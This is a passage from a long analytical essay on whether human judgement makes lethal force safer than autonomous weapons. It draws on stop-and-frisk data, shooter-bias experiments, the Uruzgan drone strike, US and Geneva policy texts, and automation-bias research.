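Renic and Schwarz think Arkin's supporters have the wrong atrocities in mind. Some of the worst killing in history was calm and systematic, and removing rage would not have prevented it. In the Boer War, the British commander Herbert Kitchener organised drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot and measured success by the weekly "bag". In Nazi camps, guards sorted prisoners by coloured triangles. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, which encouraged soldiers to count anyone in the wrong clothes as an enemy.

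Renic and Schwarz use three processes identified by the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how such systems weaken restraint. With *authorization*, people leave the moral question to whoever gave the order. With *routinization*, they concentrate on a small task, so the question never comes up. With *dehumanization*, they stop seeing the victims as people. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons would strengthen all three. Operators would defer to the machine, the work would be split among programmers, commanders and crews, and the target would be a pattern in the data. They see the same processes in the American drone programme, where an intelligence source said that analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector".

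They explicitly deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide. A machine would pursue a high body count as calmly as any other goal, so their history is a good reply to anyone who thinks a calm killer must be restrained.

But it also counts against premise 4. People were involved at every stage of these systems, and most of them presumably had ordinary feelings, which didn't stop the killing. Renic and Schwarz accept that humans constantly fall short, but they object that an autonomous weapon lacks even the capacity to relent. The value of this capacity depends on how often people use it. When American soldiers massacred hundreds of villagers at My Lai in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between some of the soldiers and the people they were about to kill. He saved several lives, but many others took part or did nothing.

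### Whether mercy makes war worse

Heller also doubts that sparing lawful targets is good. He uses another of Walzer's cases, from Anzio in Italy during the Second World War. Some British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather and hadn't noticed that he was exposed. They argued about whether to kill him, then scared him away. Their sergeant said they should have shot him, because he would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the man might have gone on to murder prisoners or Jews. He concludes that choosing not to kill is more likely to make war less humane than to make it more humane.

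A rough calculation suggests that Heller's conclusion is too strong, though the sergeant had a point. Suppose an army of 100,000 kills 20,000 enemy soldiers and 5,000 civilians over a whole war. Each of its soldiers causes a quarter of a death on average, so shooting one at random takes one life and saves about 0.25. If there is also a 10% chance that the spared man's report leads to shelling that kills five people, shooting him saves another 0.5 lives on average. The total saved is 0.75, which is less than the one life that shooting him would certainly take.

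The answer changes if the sergeant counts the lives he would save as worth twice the German's, since 0.75 then becomes 1.5. It also changes if the enemy is unusually dangerous. Alex Leveringhaus, a philosopher who defends mercy, agrees that it may be wrong to spare members of a militia on their way to commit a massacre. The calculation also leaves out whether killing more enemy soldiers would end the war sooner.

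Heller also argues that an army whose soldiers often refused to kill would lose, which would be terrible if it were defending its country. But he claims that mercy is too rare to matter much, and if it is that rare, it won't cause many defeats. Leveringhaus only wants soldiers to remain free to show mercy occasionally, and the Anzio case gives little reason to think this would be disastrous.

### Mercy without rage

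Ideally, a soldier would keep his mercy and lose his rage. This is difficult partly because both can come from caring about people. Becker and colleagues put students in a vengeful mood by having them imagine an attack on a friend, and the troops in Iraq were angry because they had lost friends. A soldier who felt nothing for his comrades would have less to avenge, but he might also feel little for a stranger's child.

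Ethics training may improve soldiers' conduct to some extent. MDedge's *Iraqi Civilians Hit Hard by Suicide Bombs* describes a study by Christopher Warner and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in 2011, of an ethics course for an American infantry brigade that used clips from popular films. After the course, the soldiers reported treating noncombatants better and were more willing to report comrades' misconduct, though they may only have learned which answers the army wanted.

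Time to reconsider may also help. In Baumann and DeSteno's last experiment, angry students could change each answer right after giving it, without seeing the picture again. They corrected enough mistakes to do about as well as calm students. A crew with a few spare seconds could do the same, though a soldier facing a real gun might not have that time.

An army could also let an operator's feelings prevent an attack, but not cause one by themselves, by requiring both a machine and a person to approve it. An angry operator couldn't attack somebody the machine had ruled out, but a merciful one could still spare somebody it had approved. The machine wouldn't need to feel anything. This would work only if the machine reliably ruled out civilians and nobody had loosened its criteria in anger after a bombing.

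## Common sense, cultural distance and prejudice

Operators who feel neither rage nor fear can still misjudge the people on the screen, because what looks suspicious to operators depends partly on where they grew up. James's attack on the human factor starts from this point. James grants that people use their implicit understanding when they decide, but denies that this understanding is sound.

### James's attack

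In the post on The Society Pages, James argues that common sense leads people into bad decisions instead of saving them from it. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. People learn common sense from the society they grow up in, which rewards some judgements and punishes others.
2. If one group dominates a society, the society rewards judgements that help to keep that group on top, whether or not they are true.
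3. People who have absorbed these judgements find them obvious, and their neighbours call them reasonable.
4. So when an institution tells people to use their common sense, they act on these judgements, often without putting them into words even to themselves.

The idea that a society can train its members to be wrong comes from the philosopher Charles Mills. He called the result an "epistemology of ignorance", meaning a way of seeing the world that produces mistakes and makes them feel like knowledge. The mistakes last because people who share them get on well with one another, and because little happens to correct them. For example, someone who crosses the road to avoid a harmless stranger never finds out that the stranger was harmless.

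James wonders whether drones might make better decisions without the human factor, but the argument from prejudice doesn't show that they would. Common sense also includes knowing what a wedding is and that children play with toys, and a bigot may know both. The argument counts mainly against people's judgements about who is dangerous, though those judgements matter most in choosing targets.

James's example is stop-and-frisk, a policy that let New York police officers stop people on "reasonable suspicion" and pat them down. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU 2019) counted more than five million stops between 2002 and 2013. For most of that period, officers made 593 stops for every gun they recovered. James cites a report that 86% of the people officers stopped and patted down for "seeming suspicious" were black or Latino. An officer who relied on a feeling that somebody looked wrong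 could engage in racial profiling without admitting it, as he would have done by giving race as a reason.

James also says that officers didn't have to cite explicit reasons, which isn't quite right. *Precinct or Prejudice* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016) explains that the law required facts an officer could articulate, and that a hunch wasn't enough. After each stop, officers had to fill in a form and tick the reasons for it. But one of the boxes was "furtive movements", which an officer could tick for almost anybody, so the form could put a gut feeling into words without making it much clearer.

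In 2013 a federal court ruled against the city in *Floyd v. City of New York*. According to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), a statistical paper on the same policy, the court found that the police had carried out stops with racial animus. The 86% figure alone couldn't have shown this, because officers concentrated their stops in areas with a lot of violent crime, where most residents were black or Hispanic. Even an unprejudiced officer working there would mostly have stopped black and Hispanic people.

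### A rule with three questions

Goel and colleagues found a better test in the 760,000 stops from 2008 to 2012 in which the officer suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon. The officer's suspicion can be checked in these stops, since the person either had a weapon or didn't. The researchers trained a statistical model on the stops from 2009 and 2010, using only what an officer could have known beforehand, such as the place, the time, the person's age and race, and the reasons on the form. They then used it to estimate the chance of finding a weapon in each of about 288,000 stops from 2011 and 2012.

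Officers found a weapon, usually a knife, in only 3% of those later stops. In 43% of them, the chance of finding one was below 1% before the stop was made. Officers found weapons on 11% of the white people they stopped, 3.6% of the Hispanic people and 2.5% of the black people, which suggests they stopped white people only on stronger evidence.

Much of this gap was due to location, because officers needed less evidence to stop anybody in some neighbourhoods, especially in public housing. To allow for this, Goel and colleagues used the model to estimate, for each stop of a black person, the chance of finding a weapon if the person had been white and everything else on the form had been the same. The average rose from 2.5% to 3.8%. So among people whose stops were otherwise recorded the same way, white people were more often armed, presumably because officers had waited for some further sign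 before stopping them. The data can't show whether officers overestimated how many black people carried weapons or knowingly applied a lower standard to them.

This only partly supports James. Much of the disparity came from decisions about where to make stops, and some of those decisions were explicit. Police training materials included instructions to question people in public housing without reasonable suspicion of trespassing. Officers could follow these instructions without any implicit understanding.

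The researchers also reduced their model to a rule that an officer could apply in the street:

| What the officer noticed | Points |
|---|---|
| Suspicious object | 3 |
| Sights and sounds of criminal activity | 1 |
| Suspicious bulge | 1 |

The officer adds up the points and makes the stop only if the total reaches a threshold for that area. Officers using this rule would have found half of the weapons with 8% of the stops. They would have found a weapon in about one stop in five, instead of one in 33. Furtive movements earn no points because they didn't help predict who was armed. The rule also requires more evidence in high-crime, mostly minority areas, where officers had stopped people on less.

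Adding up the answers to three questions appears to have worked far better than the trained intuition of the New York police. But the rule applies only to people whom officers had already decided to stop, and nobody knows how well it would work on everyone else in the street. It also depends on an officer noticing the bulge and judging an object suspicious, and the same object may look more suspicious in a black person's hand. Officers filled in the form afterwards, so one who had just found a knife may have been more likely to tick "suspicious object", which would make the rule look better than it is.

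Officers' judgement also looked much better when they had to use it sparingly. After the court rulings, they made 88% fewer weapon stops in the last four months of 2013 than in the same months of 2012, and their success rate rose from 3% to 11%. The full model would have reached 17% with the same number of stops. So part of the problem was that the police had been stopping people on almost any suspicion.

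### Shooting in a video game

A mistaken shooting, unlike a mistaken stop, can't be put right with an apology. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Police Officer's Dilemma* describes a simple video game that the psychologist Joshua Correll and his colleagues have used since 2000 to study decisions to shoot. Young men appear one at a time against backgrounds such as parks and city streets. Half are black and half are white, and each holds either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone. The player has to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" within a fraction of a second.

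In the first experiments, published in 2002, students and other members of the public were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was black, and quicker to spare an unarmed man if he was white. They also made more mistakes in the same direction. Researchers describe this second bias with a number called the criterion:

*c* = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Hits are the share of armed men the player shoots, and false alarms are the share of unarmed men the player shoots. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. A negative *c* means the player leans towards shooting.

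If a player shoots 90% of armed black men and 20% of unarmed ones, *c* is −½ × (1.28 − 0.84), or −0.22. If the same player shoots 80% of armed white men and 10% of unarmed ones, *c* is +0.22. The player is wrong 15% of the time with both groups, so an overall error rate doesn't show the bias. Most of the mistakes with black men are shootings of unarmed men, while most of those with white men are failures to shoot armed ones.

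The results for police officers are more encouraging. In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll, Park and colleagues compared officers from Denver and elsewhere with members of the public. The officers were faster and more accurate overall. They showed the same racial bias in speed as the public. However, they set the same criterion for shooting black and white men, while the public set a lower one for black men. It seems that the stereotype still came to mind and slowed the officers down, but they usually overcame it before pressing the button.

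Holding back racial bias takes effort. In *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*, Singh, Axt and colleagues (2020) gave some students practice at the game. Such practice normally makes people's decisions look like those of police officers. The students then had to play while listening to a series of numbers and saying whether each was higher or lower than the last. Under these conditions, the trained students became biased again. A soldier who is listening to a radio while checking whether someone has a gun is in much the same position.

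What people know beforehand also affects whether they shoot. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (2018), found no racial bias in officers' decisions, and civilians' bias disappeared when they learned a target's race before he appeared. They also mention Tamir Rice, a black boy of 12 whom an officer shot dead in 2014 within seconds of arriving. A dispatcher had told the officer that a black male was pointing a gun at people, but the gun was an airsoft pistol. This report may have contributed to the officer's mistake, regardless of race.

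Later studies have confirmed the bias, but their results differ in the details. Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black* reports on an analysis of 42 studies, which found that people were generally quicker to shoot armed black men and more ready to shoot black men overall. But *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2023) found no bias in either group when players had 630 milliseconds to respond, and found a bias in speed when they had 850 milliseconds.

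The newest study, *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2026), is in some ways the most relevant to drones, because it used pictures of Arab and white men. It tested 208 German police officers and 237 civilians. Both groups were faster and more accurate with armed Arab men than with armed white men, and the police were no less biased than the civilians. However, neither group was significantly more likely to shoot an unarmed Arab man than an unarmed white one. *Pulling away from the trigger* found the same pattern with black and white men. In these two studies, the bias was mostly a failure to shoot armed white men. This is less alarming for civilians than shooting unarmed men, but it endangers anyone the armed man is aiming at.

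The experiments support James's claim that people absorb a society's stereotypes, but they also suggest that training can sometimes stop a stereotype from affecting the final decision. The conditions in the experiments are much closer to a soldier's at a checkpoint than to a drone crew's. A drone crew often has hours to think, which ought to help limit the influence of stereotypes.

### Prayer in Uruzgan

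An American drone crew had nearly four hours on 21 February 2010, when it followed two SUVs and a pickup truck through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. The crew was in Nevada. Its job was to tell a team of American special forces, who were searching a village and couldn't see the vehicles, whether the people in them were a threat. When the vehicles stopped and the passengers got out to pray, one of the crew took this as proof that they were Taliban: "Praying? I mean, seriously, that's what they do." (Mother Jones' *What To Read This Morning* (2011) quotes a newspaper account that gives the remark to the camera operator, while other accounts give it to the pilot.)

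Most Afghans are Muslims, and the sun was about to rise. Shopkeepers would have been about as likely as insurgents to stop and pray, so the prayer was no evidence either way.

The passengers really did include shopkeepers, as well as students, families and people on their way to a doctor, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. They were also Hazaras, members of an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted. Holder, in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, points out that the precautions they took against the Taliban made them look like the Taliban:

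| What the Americans saw | What they took it to mean | The likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 men meeting at 5 a.m. | Insurgents reacting to the American troops | An early start on a long drive to the main road |
| Vehicles keeping together in the dark | A military convoy | Safety in numbers in Taliban territory |
| Passengers praying | A Taliban force | Dawn prayers |
| The vehicles turning away from the village | An attempt to outflank the troops | They had never been going to the village |

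Video analysts in Florida reported seeing children. The camera operator objected, "I don't think they have kids out at this hour", a common-sense assumption in Nevada that was wrong in Uruzgan. After some argument, the description was changed from children to adolescents. Two helicopters then destroyed the vehicles on the orders of the special forces commander. By the American count they killed 15 or 16 people, while village elders said 23, including boys of three and four.

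It would be unfair to blame all of this on the crew's ideas about Muslims. The threat in the area was real, as American eavesdroppers had heard insurgents nearby preparing to attack. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) describes a military investigation that called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" but also blamed two command posts for failing to analyse what was happening. A second investigator thought the first had overstated the crew's part. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the transcript of the crew's conversation as *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. Holder warns against treating it as a full explanation of the event, since that makes the failure of a large organisation look like the failure of a few people.

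Still, the transcript shows people with plenty of time using their common sense freely and getting almost everything wrong. The human factor did help in the end, because the helicopter crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes and realised that women were present. But a programmer could easily have written down this cue, just like the flowers on the wedding car.

The wedding in *Castle* has a real counterpart too. On 12 December 2013, six months after James's post, an American drone attacked a line of vehicles travelling from a wedding in Yemen and killed 12 people. American officials said the dead were militants, but Human Rights Watch investigated and concluded that some, and possibly all, were civilians. Many men in rural Yemen carry rifles, including to weddings, so a convoy of armed men is much weaker evidence of a military force there than in most countries. It isn't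 publicly known whether the operators failed to recognise the wedding, or recognised it and fired because they thought a wanted man was there, in which case their common sense worked but didn't prevent the deaths.

### People who know the place

A defender of the human factor can reply that these cases show only that the wrong people were watching. Critics of the drone programme have long complained that crews have little experience on the ground in Afghanistan. A Hazara watching the same video would surely have known why families leave before dawn, and might have guessed who was in the vehicles. The special forces team had 30 Afghan soldiers and police with it, but they could see no more of the vehicles than the Americans beside them.

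This is a good reply because it fits what Collins says about collective knowledge, which people get by living in a society, and because it identifies something armies could change. But it replaces premise 4 with a weaker claim, that *some* people have sound implicit understanding of *some* places. An army relying on this claim has to find those people and put them in front of the screen, which is difficult in a country where it has little local support.

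Local people also have local prejudices. The Taliban knew Afghanistan very well and still persecuted Hazaras. An adviser who can tell at a glance which valley a family comes from may have strong views about people from that valley, and a foreign crew would have no way to distinguish his knowledge from his prejudice.

Experience of a group doesn't always improve people's judgement of it. In the 2026 German study, police officers rated Arab faces as less trustworthy than white ones, and the difference was larger than among civilians. Officers met more Arab people at work than civilians did, but their encounters were more often unpleasant, and officers who had more bad encounters trusted Arab people less. The study can't show whether the bad encounters caused the distrust or resulted from it. But soldiers on patrol meet local people in even worse circumstances, so a year in the country might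 teach them its customs while also making them more suspicious of its people.

### Whether code would expose prejudice

James ends more hopefully, arguing that programmers who wanted a drone to be as "reasonable" as the New York police would have to turn the officers' unspoken assumptions about race into explicit instructions. Everyone could then read those instructions, and a society that claims to be past racism would have to admit that racism persists.

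This works only if people can state their prejudices. Shotwell thought they usually can, since she classed racial prejudice with common sense, as something people could put into words but mostly haven't. If she is right, premise 1 is weaker, because programmers could write down the part of common sense that James most wants to expose.

Uruzgan shows the appeal of the idea. A crew member said in passing that praying is what the Taliban do, and nobody stopped him. An officer would be very unlikely to approve code that adds points for prayer in a Muslim country, because people will let an assumption pass in conversation that they would reject if they had to sign it.

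But a written rule can still contain a prejudice if it is worded respectably, as the police form was. A programmer who would never type "stop black people" might well type "stop people who make furtive movements in a high-crime area". In the *Floyd* case, the analysts who classified stops as reasonable or unreasonable accepted that combination of reasons.

Writing reasons down is also useful because other people can then check them. Goel and colleagues could show that furtive movements didn't help to predict weapons only because officers had ticked that box on the form hundreds of thousands of times. The forms provided evidence that the reason was a bad one, even though no officer had to admit to anything.

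### Bias that nobody wrote

James was writing about hand-written programs. A program that learns from examples can pick up a prejudice without anyone stating it, just as the perceptron picked up a rule about insults.

Suppose a town has two districts with 1,000 men in each, and 5% of the men in both carry a weapon. The police search 400 men in the first district and 100 in the second, chosen at random, and find 20 weapons in the first and 5 in the second. If engineers train a program on these records to predict where the police will record a weapon, it will rate men in the first district as four times as dangerous. Every record is accurate, and nobody has written anything about either district, but the program treats a difference in how many men the police searched as a difference between the residents.

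The engineers could have avoided this by training the program to predict how often a *search* finds a weapon, which is 5% in both districts. Goel and colleagues made a similar choice when they predicted the results of stops. But someone has to notice the problem first, and it isn't visible in any line of the code.

Language models can also reject a prejudice in their answers and still show it in their decisions. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models whose developers had trained them to avoid prejudiced answers. Using a method borrowed from psychology, it had the models match words with names or groups, or choose between two people for a task. The models showed widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, including a link between race and weapons, although they seemed unbiased on standard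 tests. Those models are now old and newer ones may be better or worse, but asking a model whether it is prejudiced is still a poor way to find out, as it is with people.

The same worry now appears in the debate on autonomous weapons. As Heller reports in his 2025 essay, Bo argues that bias in military AI is almost inevitable because people label the examples, choose the system's features and decide how to evaluate it. Schwarz and Renic add that developers tend to build and test these systems on limited data, some of it artificial or unsuitable. If an army trained a program on old drone footage, using the crews' own assessments as the right answers, the program would learn to classify men who pray beside their vehicles at dawn as a hostile force, unless somebody had corrected the file from Uruzgan. Every drone that used the program would then make the same error.

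Heller accepts that these criticisms are serious but replies that they apply equally to soldiers, who also have biases and can't train for every situation. He also thinks machines are easier to correct. Researchers have reduced bias in AI systems outside the military, whereas psychologists have found it hard to remove people's biases even in good conditions, let alone in combat. The shooting experiments suggest he is a little too pessimistic about people, since trained officers often kept race out of their decisions. But the experiments also support him, because the bias returned in trained students as soon as they had something else to think about.

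### Testing with matched cases

The best argument for the machine is that people can test it far more thoroughly than they can test one another. Testers could alter only the clothes in a video of a man loading a truck, so that he seems to belong to a different ethnic group. If the program classifies one version as hostile and the other as harmless, the clothes must have caused the difference.

Suppose the testers do this with 10,000 pairs of videos, and the program flags 3% of the men in one style of dress and 4% of the men in the other. A gap that size would almost never arise by chance with so many videos, so they have found a bias. A human analyst might manage 40 pairs before getting bored, and would flag one or two men of each kind, too few to show whether the analyst is biased. The analyst would also soon notice what the test was about. The program can start each video with no memory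 of the last, and after the engineers change it, the testers can run all 20,000 videos again.

This largely answers the complaint that learned bias is invisible. Although nobody can read the bias in the program's numbers, anyone with access to the program and enough videos can measure it. James's hope might still come true, through testing rather than programmers' admissions. But an army would have to allow the tests, and would probably be reluctant to publish the results.

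However, matched cases find only the bias testers have thought of. Changing a man's clothes shows whether the program reacts to clothes. If the program treats prayer as hostile, it will flag a praying man in both versions of the video, and the test will show equal treatment of the two groups. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* describes the same problem in studies of the police. Researchers who compare only stops with the same recorded details may understate the harm to minorities, because some of those details have little to do with whether the person stopped is armed.

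To catch the mistake made in Uruzgan, testers would need to run the program on videos of innocent people praying, travelling in groups and setting out before dawn, and check that it did not target them. Testers in Nevada would be unlikely to think of this, but someone who had made the drive from Daikundi, where the passengers came from, could suggest it.

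## What a requirement of human judgement achieves

Someone who has made the drive from Daikundi might recognise an innocent convoy at a glance. That protects the people in the convoy only if the person who would recognise it sees the video in time, thinks about it and has the power to stop the attack. According to Premise 4, people both have implicit understanding and use it when they decide. Governments and campaigners who want to keep people involved usually propose a rule requiring "human judgement" or "human control" over weapons.

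### The American directive

The best-known rule of this kind is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version requires that a weapon's design "allow" commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

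"Allow" is a weak word here, because a weapon can allow judgement that nobody exercises. The directive does give judgement some support by requiring that operators have training, a display they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. But it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that the appropriate level of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting, and that people can exercise judgement through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

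NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong in the usual sense of "in the loop", because the directive sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Senior officials review most of these weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them.

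Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review. The exemption makes sense if the operator's choice of target is a real check on the machine, which is part of what premise 4 claims. If the operator accepts whatever the software proposes, the weapon gets a lighter review without being much safer. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

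The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline fell on 3 September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how he would reduce the risks if a hurried rewrite limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

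A Senate committee has proposed stronger wording. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its draft law would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has so far lacked a clear definition. The committee tries to clarify the phrase by requiring human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. If those records also covered operators' responses, they could show how often people reject a machine's suggestions. An operator who had approved 5,000 targets and refused none probably wasn't exercising much judgement, unless the machine was nearly perfect.

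### The Geneva texts

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks for "meaningful human control", for example in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). States negotiating in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears as a requirement in the *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons (CCW GGE on LAWS).

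Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that people use "control" and "judgement" interchangeably, but a person can have one without the other. A soldier who presses "approve" for every target controls each attack without judging any of them. A commander who studies a town for a week and then releases a drone that nobody can recall has exercised judgement but has no control after launch. The human factor objection needs both, since an operator with a gut feeling that an attack is wrong has to be able to stop it.

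"Context-appropriate" also leaves open when the judgement has to happen. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador chairing the talks, asked whether somebody must always oversee the weapon while it selects and attacks a target, or whether people could exercise judgement beforehand. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that a few observers urged states to emphasise that people must always keep judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions.

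By the summer of 2026 the draft had become more specific. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes paragraph 36, which required human judgement and control and listed practical measures for achieving them. Another paragraph required the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC called both paragraphs essential, and Human Rights Watch (2026) also urged states to keep paragraph 36.

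States finished a weaker report on 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch, it still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes. The final text drops ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, and all four requirements on how the weapon operates. It also covers only international humanitarian law, not all international law.

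The phrase in paragraph 36 also changed during the session. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the original wording but could accept "control and human judgment" because the new text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The loss of explainability probably matters more for the human factor. An operator who can't find out why a machine flagged a car can't easily tell whether the machine has already accounted for whatever is making her doubtful.

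The report went to the convention's Review Conference in November, where any state could block a decision. Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, kept the conference from authorising treaty negotiations. The US wanted voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference instead gave the experts a mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether it should be legally binding only after it is drafted, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding one.

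### Responsibility without understanding

These texts rest mainly on legal responsibility. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes the Geneva draft's statement that nobody can transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. The campaign adds that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. In the statement NOTUS quotes, the Pentagon also emphasises responsibility, which it assigns to the operator and the chain of command. The June memorandum has a similar emphasis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

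The ICRC comes closer to premise 3. It finds it hard to imagine autonomous weapons being used against people in realistic combat without a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. But it proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, which would protect the wounded even if operators had no special understanding of them.

Responsibility and understanding are easy to confuse because a good officer has both. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. They had been fighting for twenty hours, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he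 had made the decision and was responsible for it.

Ramos accepted responsibility as clearly as anyone could ask, but that did not prevent the mistake. He still argues that machines shouldn't make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where he thinks judgement is indispensable. He also says that AI might have helped him by pointing out contradictions in the reports. That seems a better lesson from the case than the superiority of human judgement, since he made the mistake despite being experienced, present and well informed. However, a machine that relied on the same reports might well have fired too.

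Responsibility may still make people think harder. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people simulated flight tasks with help from a computer. Participants who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance were less likely to make errors by relying on the computer. So a rule that makes operators responsible could lead them to use their understanding, provided they expect somebody to check their decisions. A drone crew that seldom hears about its mistakes has less reason to expect such checks.

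### Anthropic's objection

Machine judgement was more directly at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to the Arms Control Association, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the company in February and March 2026.

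In a public statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the best AI systems weren't yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that, without proper oversight, nobody could rely on such weapons to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day.

Amodei's argument sounds like the human factor objection but is much easier to defend, because he was talking about current systems. He said that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, and offered to help make them more reliable. His argument therefore doesn't need premises 1 or 2. It does assume something like premise 4, and his description of the troops is generous, given what happened in Uruzgan and Kabul.

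In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That argument is about who controls the software, and a court can rule on it without deciding whether a machine can judge a target.

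Anthropic's safeguards also allowed uses with a person in the loop. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Claude in the Iran war and in Operation Absolute Resolve, the January 2026 raid in Venezuela. They used it through the Maven Smart System, military software that combines intelligence and helps people find targets. ARI considers the spread of AI into such work more urgent than autonomy. Much depends here on whether people really check the software's output.

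### Deferring to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested for it in two experiments with a simulated armed drone, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one of the pictures without its symbol, and had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire.

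After each decision, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed most of their decisions, which made their answers substantially less accurate. They were also more confident when it agreed. The experimenters had shown them pictures of the civilian victims of drone strikes beforehand, so they presumably understood what a mistake would mean.

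The participants were students and other members of the public, not drone crews, and they had little to go on except a fading memory of a symbol. They could not draw on a sense of how people behave at weddings. Someone with a strong reason for her opinion might have stuck to it. Deferring also isn't foolish in itself, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose an operator is right 70% of the time when choosing between "enemy" and "civilian", and gives way to a machine in 60% of their disagreements. If the machine answers at random, they disagree half the time, and her accuracy becomes:

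0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.58

The first part covers the cases where they agree. The rest covers the cases where they disagree and she either keeps a right answer or gives up a wrong one. Her accuracy falls from 70% to 58%. But if the machine is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, the same habit raises her accuracy to 82%, and always deferring would raise it to 90%. So she needs to know how accurate her machine is, and the experiment suggests that people can be bad at judging this.

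For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, in some cases with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make operators' judgement worse if it gives them confidence in a system without teaching them much about how it fails.

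The timing of the advice matters too. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues had people judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement. An army could therefore ask operators to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's advice. This wouldn't solve the problem, since Holbrook's participants had already decided when the robot spoke and most still deferred to it.

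*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, mostly outside the military, and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better. Adding an operator is therefore most useful where human understanding is superior, and a rule requiring human judgement can't make it so.

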